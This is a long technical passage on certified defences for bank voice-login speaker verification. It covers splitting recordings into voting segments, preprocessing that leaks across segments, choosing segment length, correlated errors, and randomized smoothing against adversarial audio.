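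Automatic gain control can spread a change further. It turns the volume down after a loud sound and gradually restores it, so a burst also changes the speech that follows. Suppose a burst halves the gain, and the shortfall then decays exponentially with a time constant of half a second. Five seconds later, a full-scale sample would still be off by about three-quarters of a 16-bit step, often enough to change its stored value. Treating the burst and those five seconds as one altered stretch gives k = 4, so the bank would need a unanimous vote. Even then, the five-second cutoff is arbitrary, because an exponential recovery never quite finishes. The bank's app should switch gain control off or record the samples before gain control changes them.

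Codecs, which compress audio for storage or transmission, differ in how far they spread a change in the audio. A-law and µ-law, two formats used in telephone networks, encode each sample separately, so changing one sample doesn't affect the others. FLAC is lossless, so decoding returns the original samples. ADPCM encodes the difference between each sample and a prediction based on earlier ones, and adjusts its step size as it goes. Speech codecs such as AMR and Speex carry information from one short frame to the next. An MP3 encoder can save unused bits from one frame for a later one, so a burst can change how accurately it encodes the speech afterwards. These effects may fade, but the bank would have to prove when they end.

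*ReDimNet2+* trains on all of these formats, along with other distortions and much more speech. Its equal error rate over 26 kinds of degraded audio fell from 7.21% to 1.99%. Such training makes a network more tolerant of codecs, but it doesn't stop a burst from changing later samples.

An app can solve this by splitting the raw microphone samples on the phone and encoding each segment with a freshly started codec, or by sending the recording in a lossless format. On an ordinary phone call, the bank controls neither the handset nor the network, so strictly speaking its certificate covers only changes made after decoding. It doesn't cover the bystander with a loudspeaker, whose sound passes through the customer's phone before decoding. He was the attacker who best fitted the segment budget, so a bank that wants a guarantee against him needs an app that sends audio in one of these two ways.

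### Resampling, enhancement and silence removal

Telephone audio often has 8,000 samples a second, while many speaker networks expect 16,000. Resampling software fills in the missing samples with weighted sums of nearby ones. If the filter spans 64 output samples, it lengthens a burst by at most 63 samples, or about four milliseconds. A recursive filter feeds its own output back in, so its response has no fixed end. If the software resamples by transforming the entire recording at once, any input sample can affect every output sample. The bank can split the recording first and resample each segment separately, or use a filter of known length and add the filter's length to the burst's.

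Speech enhancement must also run on each segment separately. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, placed neural networks in front of a speaker identification system to rebuild the incoming speech without the attacker's perturbation. Their best combination used random noise and a vocoder, which generates a waveform from speech features. This combination averaged 93% accuracy under attack, compared with 52% for the undefended system.

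If a network like this processed the full recording before the split, a burst in one segment could affect how the network rebuilt the others. A bank could still use the network by running it on each segment separately and treating it as part of the base model, since the vote count works for any base model. Any random noise has to come from a fixed seed for each segment, so that the same samples always produce the same vote.

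Voice activity detection, which removes stretches without speech, can let a change in one segment affect the others. Suppose the detector discards every frame more than 30 decibels below the loudest frame in the recording. A burst 20 decibels louder than the loudest speech raises the cut-off by 20 decibels, so the detector now discards speech frames 10 to 30 decibels below the old peak in all ten segments. If the system removes silence before splitting, a single changed decision also moves every later boundary, as an insertion would. The bank should split the recording first, then use a fixed threshold or one computed within each segment.

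### Frames that straddle a boundary

The next step computes features from overlapping frames. With 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second, each frame covers 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the one before. A single sample can belong to three frames, and a half-second burst can overlap 53.

A 20-second recording yields 1,998 frames. If the bank computes them all and then cuts the spectrogram into blocks of 200 frames, the last two frames of the first block cover samples 31,681 to 32,080 and 31,841 to 32,240. The first segment ends at sample 32,000, so the block includes the first 240 samples, or 15 milliseconds, of the next segment. A one-sample click there changes the features of two segments, although the formula for disjoint segments gives k = 1.

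The leak is small enough to include in the formula as h = 240, and the half-second burst still gives k = 2. But splitting the waveform before computing features removes the leak. Each two-second segment then yields 198 frames, and the recording loses only the 18 frames that straddle the nine boundaries.

Some systems add delta features, which describe how fast the other features are changing. A common formula for frame i uses the two frames on either side:

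d_i = [(c_(i+1) − c_(i−1)) + 2(c_(i+2) − c_(i−2))] / 10.

Applying the delta calculation again to measure acceleration extends its reach to four frames on either side. One frame's features then depend on 1,680 samples, or 105 milliseconds. Computing the deltas after the split makes each frame's features depend only on samples within its segment. Copies of the segment's first and last frames replace the missing neighbors at its edges.

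Mean and variance normalization subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. If a half-second burst raises a feature by three standard deviations in the 53 frames it touches, the mean over the full recording rises by 0.08 of a standard deviation. The standard deviation grows by 11%, which shrinks the feature's normalized variations by a tenth in all the other frames. These shifts are smaller than the click's effect on peak normalization, but they also invalidate the proof.

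The remedy is to compute both statistics within the segment or fix them in advance. Normalizing each segment separately can match how the network was trained. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) trained *ECAPA-TDNN*, a widely used speaker network, on random two-second crops and subtracted the mean from each crop.

Even when the waveform is split, the network can compute ordinary filterbank features, the energies in a set of frequency bands, within each segment instead of reading the raw waveform. Topbas and colleagues give some reason to prefer these features. They compared three pairs of models under three kinds of distortion, and the filterbank model degraded less than its waveform counterpart in all nine comparisons.

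### Speaker networks mix the whole recording

If a bank ran the network once on the full recording and split its output by time to save computation, a change in one segment would affect the output for all the others in most modern speaker networks.

ECAPA-TDNN does this mixing in several places. Its squeeze-and-excitation layers average each channel of features over all the frames. The network uses these averages to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, then multiplies the channel by that weight in every frame. A burst in the first segment changes the averages, and therefore the features in the tenth segment.

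The network then combines the frames by attentive pooling, which gives more weight to frames that it scores as informative. If frame i has score e_i in some channel, its weight there is

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ exp(e_j),

where the sum runs over all frames. Raising the score of a few frames therefore lowers the weight of all the rest. The scores themselves also depend on the mean and standard deviation of the features over the recording.

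Switching to another kind of convolutional network doesn't necessarily help. For example, one of the two baselines in *PCF* (2023) is a ResNet followed by the same attentive pooling.

Transformers mix information across segments even more thoroughly. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a large speech transformer on up to 94,000 hours of unlabelled audio. Each output of its early layers covers only 25 milliseconds of sound, with a new output every 20 milliseconds. The next layer adds information about position by combining 128 of these outputs, which span more than 2.5 seconds, longer than a segment in the 20-second login. Self-attention then computes each new output as a weighted sum over every frame in the recording, so the output for second 3 can depend on sound from second 19. The largest version repeats this in 24 layers.

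Experiments on images show how much damage a small patch can do when each feature depends on a large part of the input. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier in which each local feature can depend on a square of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the photographs it was given. On a ten-class set of photographs, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%. The combined prediction was wrong for 99.1% of the images. If features like these voted on the answer, the patch could affect more than 3% of the votes.

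Even in a network without attention, the outputs may not line up with the segments. One of the convolutional models that Topbas and colleagues tested produces an output every 160 milliseconds. A two-second segment would contain 12.5 outputs, so at least one would cross a segment boundary.

### Checking four published systems

The table lists what the papers report for four speaker verification systems. Yakovlev, Makarov and colleagues introduced ReDimNet in *Reshape Dimensions Network for Speaker Recognition* (2024), and Yakovlev and Okhotnikov followed it with ReDimNet2.

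| System | Input and normalization | Mixing across time |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 25 ms frames every 10 ms; mean subtraction; no voice activity detection | Squeeze-and-excitation; attentive pooling with recording-wide statistics |
| WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN on top | Raw waveform; no voice activity detection | Wide position layer and self-attention, followed by ECAPA-TDNN's own mixing |
| ReDimNet | 25 ms frames every 15 ms; mean normalization | Self-attention in some versions; attentive pooling with recording-wide context |
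| ReDimNet2 | 25 ms frames every 10 ms; mean normalization | Self-attention; attentive pooling |

All four would break the condition if the bank ran them on the full recording and split the features afterwards. They can meet it if the bank gives the network one segment's waveform at a time and computes the normalization from that segment, because attention and pooling then mix only that segment's frames. But the WavLM and ReDimNet papers report error rates on full-length test recordings, so their published accuracy doesn't carry over to separate segments.

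Even when the segments are separate inputs, they can affect each other's features through ECAPA-TDNN's batch normalization, which rescales features using averages. During training, it computes those averages over all the examples in a batch, but in normal use it applies stored values. If someone leaves the network in training mode and processes the ten segments as one batch, each segment's features will depend on the other nine.

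The last steps before the vote can keep the segments independent. Three of these papers use adaptive score normalization, which adjusts a score according to how closely the embeddings match a collection of other speakers. Desplanques and colleagues built their collection from the training data, with 1,000 speakers for their main tests. If the collection is fixed and the system normalizes each segment's score separately, each segment's vote still depends only on that segment. Chen, Wang and colleagues also adjusted the scores of their best systems for recording quality. A bank that does this should measure the quality of each segment rather than of the whole call.

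### Can one pass keep the segments apart?

A network can process the full recording in one run without mixing the segments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, did this for images by restricting self-attention to pixels within the same strip, which let their network process many strips in parallel. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, their larger model reached 78.58% accuracy and 41.70% certified accuracy. They also changed the training, so the attention restriction wasn't the only reason for this result. A speech transformer would need the same restriction in every layer that combines frames, which in WavLM includes the position layer.

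Xiang and colleagues instead used convolutional networks whose features each depend on only a small area of the image. They compared this with classifying separate strips, using the same method to combine the results, and neither approach was clearly better. The small-area network certified more images on ImageNet with a 2% patch (26.0% against 15.7%), while separate strips certified more on CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch (57.7% against 47.3%).

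Removing the mixing makes speaker networks less accurate. When Desplanques and colleagues removed the squeeze-and-excitation layers from a smaller ECAPA-TDNN, its equal error rate rose from 1.01% to 1.27%. Removing only the recording-wide statistics from the pooling instead raised it to 1.03%. Yakovlev and colleagues found that a ReDimNet with convolution but no attention had an average equal error rate of 1.01% over three trial lists, compared with 0.95% with both. None of these changes alone would make the segments independent, because the networks still pooled over the full recording.

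The main advantage of a single pass is speed. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* describes the original strip method as about a hundred times slower than a standard image model, because the strips overlap heavily. Ten disjoint audio segments contain no more sound than the original recording, so a bank would gain little from a specially modified network, and separate runs are easier to check.

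### Splitting by frequency instead of time

A steady whistle affects every time segment but occupies only a narrow range of frequencies. This suggests dividing the recording by frequency instead, with one model voting on the lowest band, another on the next band up, and so on. An attacker confined to one band could then change only one vote.

The bands are hard to keep apart. Analysing sound in short frames spreads even a pure tone over neighbouring frequencies, an effect known as spectral leakage. With a 25-millisecond Hann window, a common choice that fades each frame in and out, the main peak of a tone is 160 hertz wide. Weaker peaks continue across the rest of the spectrum. The strongest is about 31 decibels below the main peak, which can still be louder than the speech in a quiet band. The usual filterbanks mix the bands further because neighbouring filters overlap. A microphone that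 distorts a loud tone also creates frequencies at multiples of the original.

The bank could avoid leakage between frames by transforming the entire recording at once and assigning each frequency coefficient to exactly one band. The attack budget would then have to limit the attacker to the coefficients in certain bands, but any sound that starts and stops has some energy outside any narrow band. A single-sample click has equal energy at every frequency, so it changes every vote. Most of the attacks described earlier can also use the full range of frequencies, because their designers limited volume or duration instead.

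Combining the two kinds of split doesn't solve the problem. Ten segments with four bands each give 40 votes, so a majority is 21. A half-second burst touches two segments in all four bands, or eight votes, the same 20% as before. A whistle that stayed entirely in one band would touch ten votes, so the bank could certify an acceptance with 31. If the whistle leaked into one more band, it would touch 20 votes, and the bank couldn't certify even a unanimous acceptance.

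Each model would also have to recognise the speaker from only a quarter of the spectrum. On a traditional phone line, which carries little above about 3,400 hertz, the highest bands might contain almost no speech. A frequency split might suit a sensor whose channels are physically separate, but splitting by time is better for voice login.

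## Choose the segment length and estimate its cost

A bank that splits recordings by time still has to choose the segment length, s. Shorter segments give more votes, and a burst affects a smaller share of them. But each vote then uses less speech, so it is wrong more often.

The table shows the first part of this trade-off for a 20-second login, a half-second burst, and a system that accepts when more than half the segments vote to accept.

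| Segment length | Segments | k | Accept votes needed for a certificate | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 | 2 | Impossible | – |
| 4 s | 5 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 s | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 1 s | 20 | 2 | 13 | 65% |
| 0.5 s | 40 | 2 | 23 | 57.5% |
| 0.25 s | 80 | 3 | 44 | 55% |

Shortening the segments from two seconds to one lowers the required share by 15 percentage points, but shortening them from half a second to a quarter lowers it by only 2.5. The share stays above 52.5% however short the segments are, because the burst covers 2.5% of the recording.

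### How error rates rise as speech gets shorter

Duration is only a rough measure of how much information a segment contains about the speaker. When Topbas and colleagues tested sign-only audio at full length, the equal error rate of a convolutional network that reads filterbank features rose from 1.06% to 17.09%. Restoring the slow rise and fall in loudness lowered it only to 16.68%, while restoring the fine shape of the waveform lowered it to 10.42%. Two seconds of badly clipped speech may therefore contain less information about the speaker than one second of clean speech.

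A network can verify speakers nearly as well from four seconds of speech as from a full recording. *ReDimNet2+* reports that the public version of ReDimNet2 had an EER of 1.60% on random four-second windows from VoxCeleb1's original trial list, compared with a published 0.29% on full recordings. Retraining on more data and longer crops lowered the four-second EER to 0.35%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of duration, but it suggests that much of the original gap came from the training rather than from a lack of speech.

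The losses are larger below two seconds. The table gives equal error rates from two studies. In *FineSpeaker*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut 16 short pieces from each recording and scored them separately, so both sides of a comparison appear to have been short. In *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (last two rows), Myoung, Han and colleagues (2025) kept one side at full length, which is closer to comparing a segment with a stored template.

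| Network | Test recordings | Full | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (a 2020 design) | VoxCeleb1, original list | 0.98% | – | 2.88% | 7.41% | 18.61% |
| ReDimNet-B4 | VoxCeleb1, original list | 0.57% | – | 1.62% | 4.17% | 11.25% |
| FineSpeaker | VoxCeleb1, original list | 0.67% | – | 1.73% | 3.84% | 9.12% |
| FineSpeaker | VoxCeleb1, harder list | 1.63% | – | 3.32% | 6.39% | 12.67% |
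| FineSpeaker | CN-Celeb (Chinese speech) | 7.64% | – | 14.19% | 17.64% | 20.98% |
| WavLM with added features | VoxCeleb1, original list | 0.77% | 0.89% | 1.21% | 2.24% | – |
| WavLM with added features | VoxCeleb1, harder list | 1.89% | 2.08% | 2.43% | 4.02% | – |

On VoxCeleb1, the error rate roughly doubles each time the speech length halves below two seconds. On CN-Celeb, the error rate starts much higher and rises more slowly as the speech gets shorter.

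A network's error rate on full-length recordings can be a poor guide to its error rate on short segments. Myoung and colleagues built two simple systems on different pretrained speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Their full-length error rates were almost the same, at 1.37% and 1.34%. At one second, the wav2vec 2.0 system's error rate rose to 3.33% and the HuBERT system's to 7.35%.

Distant microphones make it much harder to recognise speakers from short speech. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched one-second test recordings against five-second enrolment recordings. Three networks with ordinary training had error rates of 3.9% to 4.8% on VoxCeleb1's original list, but 17.1% to 18.5% on VOiCES, which contains speech recorded across noisy, echoing rooms. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their system assigned synthetic speech to known speakers. For turns of one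 to two seconds, accuracy was 98.2% on clean audio and 77.4% with simulated room and device changes, though they warn that they had few turns this short to test. For longer turns, accuracy was above 99% in both conditions.

Published figures may also overstate how well short segments work, because of where the researchers cut the recordings. Myoung and colleagues took their short segments from the middle of each recording, where people are usually talking. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) also cuts at the midpoint, partly to avoid empty segments. A segment vote has to use the beginning, the end and the pauses as well.

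### Twenty seconds of speech, with independent errors

Suppose each segment of a genuine login wrongly votes to reject with probability p, independently of the others. With n segments, the probability that the bank can certify acceptance is

Σ C(n, j) (1 − p)ʲ pⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from t + k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j segments out of n. For an impostor, p is the probability that a segment wrongly votes to accept. The bank can certify rejection when at most t − k − 1 segments do so.

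The table applies this to the 20-second login with k = 2 and a majority rule. The error rates are assumptions, and each row uses the same rate for genuine speakers and impostors.

| Segments | Error per segment | Genuine speaker certified | Impostor's rejection certified | Impostor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 2 s | 10% | 93% | 98.7% | 0.015% |
| Ten of 2 s | 20% | 68% | 87.9% | 0.64% |
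| Twenty of 1 s | 20% | 97% | 99.0% | 0.056% |

The rejection figures are higher because the system rejects on a tie, so a certified rejection needs one correct vote fewer.

By this calculation, the bank should prefer one-second segments even if they are wrong twice as often as two-second segments. Two-second segments achieve 93% certified acceptances when 10% of them are wrong, and one-second segments would not fall to that level until about 23% of them were wrong.

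Some of that advantage depends on the burst staying short. The office echoes described earlier would raise k to 3 for one-second segments, so the bank could certify 91% of genuine logins instead of 97%. The result for two-second segments wouldn't change.

The impostor figures look too optimistic. In the first row, one impostor in ten passes each segment, but the vote accepts only 1.5 in 10,000, close to the rate that NIST asks of biometric systems. The vote can reach that rate only if an impostor's result on each segment is independent of the results on the others.

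### Segments fail together

The segments of one login have a lot in common. If the customer has a cold, she has it for all 20 seconds. A cheap microphone or a noisy street affects most of her votes too. Every segment is also compared with the same template, so all her scores tend to fall as the template ages. An impostor whose voice happens to resemble hers has that advantage in every segment.

Topbas and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how much shared causes matter. When they estimated the uncertainty in their error rates, resampling whole speakers gave intervals about six times as wide as resampling individual trials. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trials, so their test list of 37,611 trials was about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. This evidence comes from different recordings of the same people. Segments from one recording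 also share the microphone, the room and the day, so their errors may be more closely linked.

A simple way to model this is to give each call its own error rate. Segments within the call then fail independently at that rate. If the rates follow a beta distribution with mean p, the number of failed segments follows a beta-binomial distribution. The correlation ρ between two segments' errors determines how much calls differ, because the standard deviation of the rates is

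√(ρ p (1 − p)).

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.1, this is about 13 percentage points, so some calls go almost perfectly and others go badly throughout.

At ρ = 0.1, the share of calls with certified acceptance falls from 93% to 87% for the ten two-second segments with 10% errors. For the twenty one-second segments it falls from 97% to 86%, so they no longer have an advantage. At ρ = 0.2, the two-second segments do better, at 85% against 82%. Ten segments with 20% errors stay at about 67% because they already average the eight correct votes required, and calls with fewer errors than usual offset calls with more.

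False acceptances change far more. At ρ = 0.1, the ten segments with 10% errors accept 0.9% of impostors instead of 0.015%, and the twenty segments accept 3.6% instead of 0.056%. Correlated errors affect how often genuine speakers are certified and how often impostors are accepted, but the certificate remains valid in every case because it only requires that one segment's samples can't influence another segment's vote.

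Correlation also limits the benefit of adding segments. For estimating a call's average vote, n correlated votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, ten segments are worth 5.3 votes and twenty are worth 6.9. Even an unlimited number would be worth only ten.

The next table applies both models to the error rates that Yin and colleagues measured on CN-Celeb. The voting results and the value of ρ are illustrative.

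| Segments | Measured EER | Genuine certified, independent | Genuine certified, ρ = 0.1 | Impostor accepted, independent | Impostor accepted, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 2 s | 14.2% | 84% | 79% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| Twenty of 1 s | 17.6% | 98% | 90% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| Forty of 0.5 s | 21.0% | Over 99.9% | 92% | 0.001% | 3.6% |

If errors were independent, the bank should cut the recording as finely as possible, because shorter segments would keep increasing certified logins and reducing admitted impostors. With modest correlation, going from one-second to half-second segments certifies two percentage points more logins but admits almost 50% more impostors. The bank could require more votes to keep them out, but that would cancel the gain in certified logins. It would need to measure the correlation ρ at each length, because ρ may change as segments get shorter.

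### What image researchers learned from varying the strips

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* examines the same choice for images, where the base model sees one vertical strip at a time. Its largest transformer was trained on 19-pixel-wide strips of ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide. Testing it on 37-pixel strips instead raised ordinary accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%, but certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%. Individual votes were more accurate with the wider strips, but the patch could affect 68 votes instead of 50, so the winning class needed a larger lead to be certified.

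On CIFAR-10's much smaller images, the best width was four pixels, and performance dropped steeply with wider strips. The right size therefore depends on both the patch size and how much information a piece contains.

The strip width used in training mattered much more for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, than for the transformer of similar size. When ResNet-50 was trained on 19-pixel strips, testing it on 37-pixel strips raised its certified accuracy only from 18.3% to 19.0%. Training it on 37-pixel strips as well raised its certified accuracy to 27%. Changing the training width improved the transformer by at most 1.3 percentage points. The convolutional networks also overfitted to the strips, and stopping ResNet-50's training earlier added nearly ten percentage points of certified accuracy.

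The results for stride, the distance between the starts of neighbouring strips, show the effect of rounding. With 19-pixel strips starting every ten pixels, the largest transformer had the same certified accuracy, 36.9%, for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image, because either patch can touch five strips.

Rounding matters for audio too. With a one-second burst, one-second segments give k = 2, but 0.95-second segments give k = 3. The shorter segments add only one complete vote, and the bank would need 14 votes out of 21 instead of 13 out of 20. When choosing between similar lengths, the bank should prefer one just longer than the burst.

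The accuracy figures probably don't carry over to speech. Nearly doubling the strip width gained about four points of accuracy, whereas doubling speech from one second to two roughly halves the error rate on VoxCeleb1. An object may fill only a few strips of a photograph, while a voice is present whenever the caller speaks. The image model chooses among the classes it was trained on, but a speaker network has to recognise customers who weren't in its training data. The more useful lesson for a bank is to match the training to the segment length.

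### Train on segments of the length chosen

Jung and colleagues found that adding shorter crops to the training improved speaker verification on short recordings. They first trained ECAPA-TDNN on the usual two-second crops. With a five-second enrolment recording and a one-second test recording, the model's error rate on VoxCeleb1's original list was 4.84%. Adding one-second crops to the training reduced this to 3.97%. Their own method, which also makes part of the embedding specialise in short speech, reduced it to 3.66%.

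Large-margin fine-tuning had the opposite effect. It continues training on longer crops, here six seconds, and requires a wider separation between speakers. The full-length error rate improved from 1.08% to 0.94%, but the one-second rate rose to 5.67%. On VOiCES, the one-second rate rose from 18.53% to 22.67%. ReDimNet2+ used the same kind of fine-tuning to reach its best four-second results, so a bank shouldn't assume it would do equally well on one-second segments.

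Training on very short speech can also reduce accuracy on longer speech. When Yin and colleagues trained their network on short pieces, its error rate fell from 9.12% to 8.80% at half a second but rose from 1.73% to 2.04% at two seconds. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) describes a system that adds stored speaker information to short recordings. Its baseline had an error rate of 2.39% at three seconds and 18.44% at one second. Retraining on short segments accounted for part of the new system's improvement over the baseline, but at three seconds the new system did worse.

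The training crops should come from the same parts of a call as the segments, including the start, the end and the pauses between phrases. The threshold τ also has to be set from the scores of segments of the chosen length, since a threshold set for full recordings could reject too many short segments.

### Pauses and very short commands

A long silence can prevent the bank from certifying a call even when the network recognises the customer's voice well. If she stops talking five seconds before the recording ends, five of the twenty one-second segments are silent and abstain. If the bank still requires 13 accept votes, they must come from the remaining 15 segments. With 20% independent errors, the bank can then certify only 40% of calls, compared with 97% when she talks throughout. With two-second segments, all eight that contain any speech must vote for her, which happens in at most 43%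 of calls even if the error rate is only 10%.

The bank can reduce this effect by using the earlier rule that the lead must exceed 2k and counting silent segments for neither side. With one-second segments, she then needs 10 of the 15 votes, which she gets in 94% of calls. With two-second segments, she needs seven of the eight votes, which she gets in 81% of calls. Shorter segments do better because they fit more closely around the silence.

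This rule needs a minimum number of accept votes. Otherwise a recording with five accepted seconds and 15 seconds of silence would pass with a certificate. The bank must also check that the recording would still meet the minimum after losing k accept votes.

The certificate doesn't hold if a burst changes the length of the recording, so the recording time should be fixed and the prompt long enough to fill it. If recording continued until the software had detected 20 seconds of speech, a burst could change the length by affecting the detector.

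Short pauses are a reason to choose longer segments. A one-second segment that is half silent gives the network only half a second of speech, which more than doubles the error rate on VoxCeleb1. A two-second segment with the same pause still contains a second and a half of speech.

Very short commands are hard to certify. A two-second command split into four half-second segments can't be certified, because the half-second burst can touch two of them. Quarter-second segments give eight votes with k = 3, and all eight must agree. Splitting the command into twenty 0.1-second segments raises k to 6, and 17 of the 20 votes must agree. Even with half-second segments, the best network in the earlier table has an error rate of 9% on VoxCeleb1 and 21% on CN-Celeb.

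The 40-millisecond representations from Yin and colleagues can't serve as independent votes, even though their error rate of 4.74% was lower than that of half-second pieces. The network computed them from a three-second input, and its attention layer alone combines about a second of sound around each point, so a burst could change many of them at once. They are still useful for finding where one speaker stops and another starts.

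For a two-second command, the device should either ask for a longer phrase or do without the certificate.

### Computing cost

Running the network on separate segments takes about as much computation as running it on the full recording. In the image experiments, the time to process a strip grew roughly in proportion to its width. In speech transformers, attention may even need less computation, because splitting a 20-second recording into ten segments reduces the number of comparisons between frames to about a tenth.

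Each input also has some fixed overhead. Zhang, Li and colleagues took 65.6 milliseconds to compute an ECAPA-TDNN embedding for one spoken turn. At that rate, processing twenty segments one after another would take 1.3 seconds. Short segments should be quicker, though, and a server can process them together.

Shorter segments also lose more of the frames that straddle boundaries. Forty segments lose 78 frames, or about 4% of the recording, while ten segments lose 18 frames.

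Training is likely to account for most of the cost, because the bank needs a suitable network for each length it wants to compare. Yin and colleagues trained for 85 passes through their data on eight graphics processors. Fine-tuning an existing network is cheaper. Jung and colleagues did it with 30 passes on one processor.

### A procedure for choosing s

For a 20-second login and a half-second burst, two-second segments are a sensible starting point, and one-second segments are the main alternative. The bank can then choose the length as follows.

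1. Fix the recording time and the longest burst to be covered, including echoes and any leakage between segments. Calculate k for a few lengths, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 seconds, and drop any length at which even a unanimous vote would fail.

2. Collect genuine and impostor recordings through the real app or phone line. Include logins made weeks or months after enrolment, and keep the speakers used for training, for choosing s and for the final test separate.

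3. Fine-tune a network for each remaining length, using crops of that length from every part of the recordings. Stop when its error rate on other speakers stops improving.

4. Split each recording used for the choice and count its actual votes. Try several values of τ and t at each length, and record how many impostors the system accepts and how many genuine logins it can certify. Using whole recordings includes the correlation automatically, so there is no need to assume a value for ρ.

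5. Discard every setting that accepts too many impostors. Among the rest, pick the one that certifies the most genuine logins, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling speakers rather than segments or trials.

6. If two lengths are too close to separate, take the longer one. Its k is less likely to rise if the burst or its echo lasts longer than expected.

7. Fix s before looking at any live call. It may depend on the number of samples, which the attacker can't change within this budget, but not on the sound itself, since a burst could then move the boundaries.

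## Cover noise spread over the whole recording

Faint noise that runs from start to finish touches every segment, so the vote count can't certify anything against it, whatever the segment length.

Attacks of this kind get stronger with more computing time, so a test that stops after a few steps can badly understate the danger. Bai and colleagues attacked four unprotected networks that they had full access to. For ECAPA-TDNN, the equal error rate rose from 1.25% to 17.20% after five steps of a standard attack, 33.75% after ten and 75.75% after fifty.

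The bank can cover such noise only up to a limited size. The usual measure of size is the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the samples. The usual method for covering this noise is randomized smoothing.

### How added noise produces a guarantee

The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, runs the model, and repeats this with fresh noise many times. The smoothed decision is the one the model would give most often over an unlimited number of noisy copies. If the model gives that decision for a share p of the copies, and p is more than half, then no perturbation with a norm below

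R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that a share p of the values fall below, which is 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019 for any classifier.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy recordings, one centred on the original x and one on the altered x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily. The model gives a noisy recording the same answer whichever cloud it came from, so its answers over the two clouds must be similar. In the worst case, the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

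The system estimates p from N copies and uses a lower confidence bound on p. If all N copies agree, that bound is α^(1/N), where α is the accepted probability of error. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 99.93%, so R cannot exceed 3.2σ for any recording. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to 3.8σ.

### A certificate for identifying speakers

Korzh and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to speaker identification by averaging embeddings instead of counting votes. Their smoothed embedding g(x) is the average embedding of the noisy copies. Let c₁ be the template closest to g(x) and c₂ the second closest. They compute

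φ = 1/2 + g(x) · (c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

and obtain the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(φ). Each embedding has length 1, so φ lies between 0 and 1 and can take the place of p. It is above one half when g(x) is closer to c₁ than to c₂.

The tests used VoxCeleb, with 1,118 enrolled speakers, five enrolment recordings each, and three-second test recordings from 118 speakers. With σ = 0.01, smoothing raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 0.34% to 0.89%, and that of a second network, Pyannote, from 1.17% to 1.40%. More noise gave larger certified radii but lower accuracy. The new method certified slightly more recordings than an earlier one for smoothed embeddings. It gave smaller radii than ordinary smoothing of class probabilities, which requires a classifier trained for a fixed set of speakers.

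The averaging may explain the smaller radii. Even if g(x) matches c₁ perfectly and the two templates are at right angles, φ is only 0.854 and R is 1.05σ, or 0.0105. If samples range from −1 to 1, a perturbation of that norm spread evenly over three seconds changes each sample by about 1.6 steps at 16-bit resolution.

Korzh and colleagues certified more recordings at a given radius when the recordings were longer, up to a point. However, the same radius corresponds to fainter noise in a longer recording, because the same norm is spread over more samples. For speech at the same level, the noise is 8 decibels fainter in a 20-second recording than in a three-second one.

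Two details of the method need correcting before anyone relies on it. The second-closest template doesn't always determine the nearest decision boundary. For example, if three templates lie on a circle at 0°, 30° and −60°, and g(x) points to −10°, the second-closest template is the one at 30°. Its boundary with the template at 0° is 25° away, but the boundary between the templates at 0° and −60° is only 20° away. With this layout, one can construct an embedding function for which the method gives a radius of 0.239σ, although a perturbation of 0.23σ changes the decision. Computing φ for every other enrolled speaker and using the smallest value fixes this with little extra work.

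The other problem is that the error probability at the default settings is far too high for a guarantee. Each confidence interval can fail with probability α, and the method needs one for every enrolled speaker plus one for φ. Korzh and colleagues give the total as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K is the number of speakers. With their defaults of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, the total is about 67%, which is an allowance for error and not a measured failure rate. Setting α to one in a million reduces it to 0.1% and widens the intervals by less than 40%.

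### A threshold version for verification

The theorem of Korzh and colleagues requires two enrolled speakers, so it does not apply to verification, but randomized smoothing does not have this requirement. Once the bank has fixed the customer's template and the threshold τ, its verifier is a binary classifier. The bank can count how many noisy copies score at least τ and apply R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the share that do. If p is 99%, the radius is 2.33σ.

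A version closer to theirs averages the scores. Let s̄ be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies and the template, and accept the caller if s̄ is at least τ. Since (1 + s̄)/2 lies between 0 and 1, the same proof gives

R = σ [Φ⁻¹((1 + s̄)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2)]

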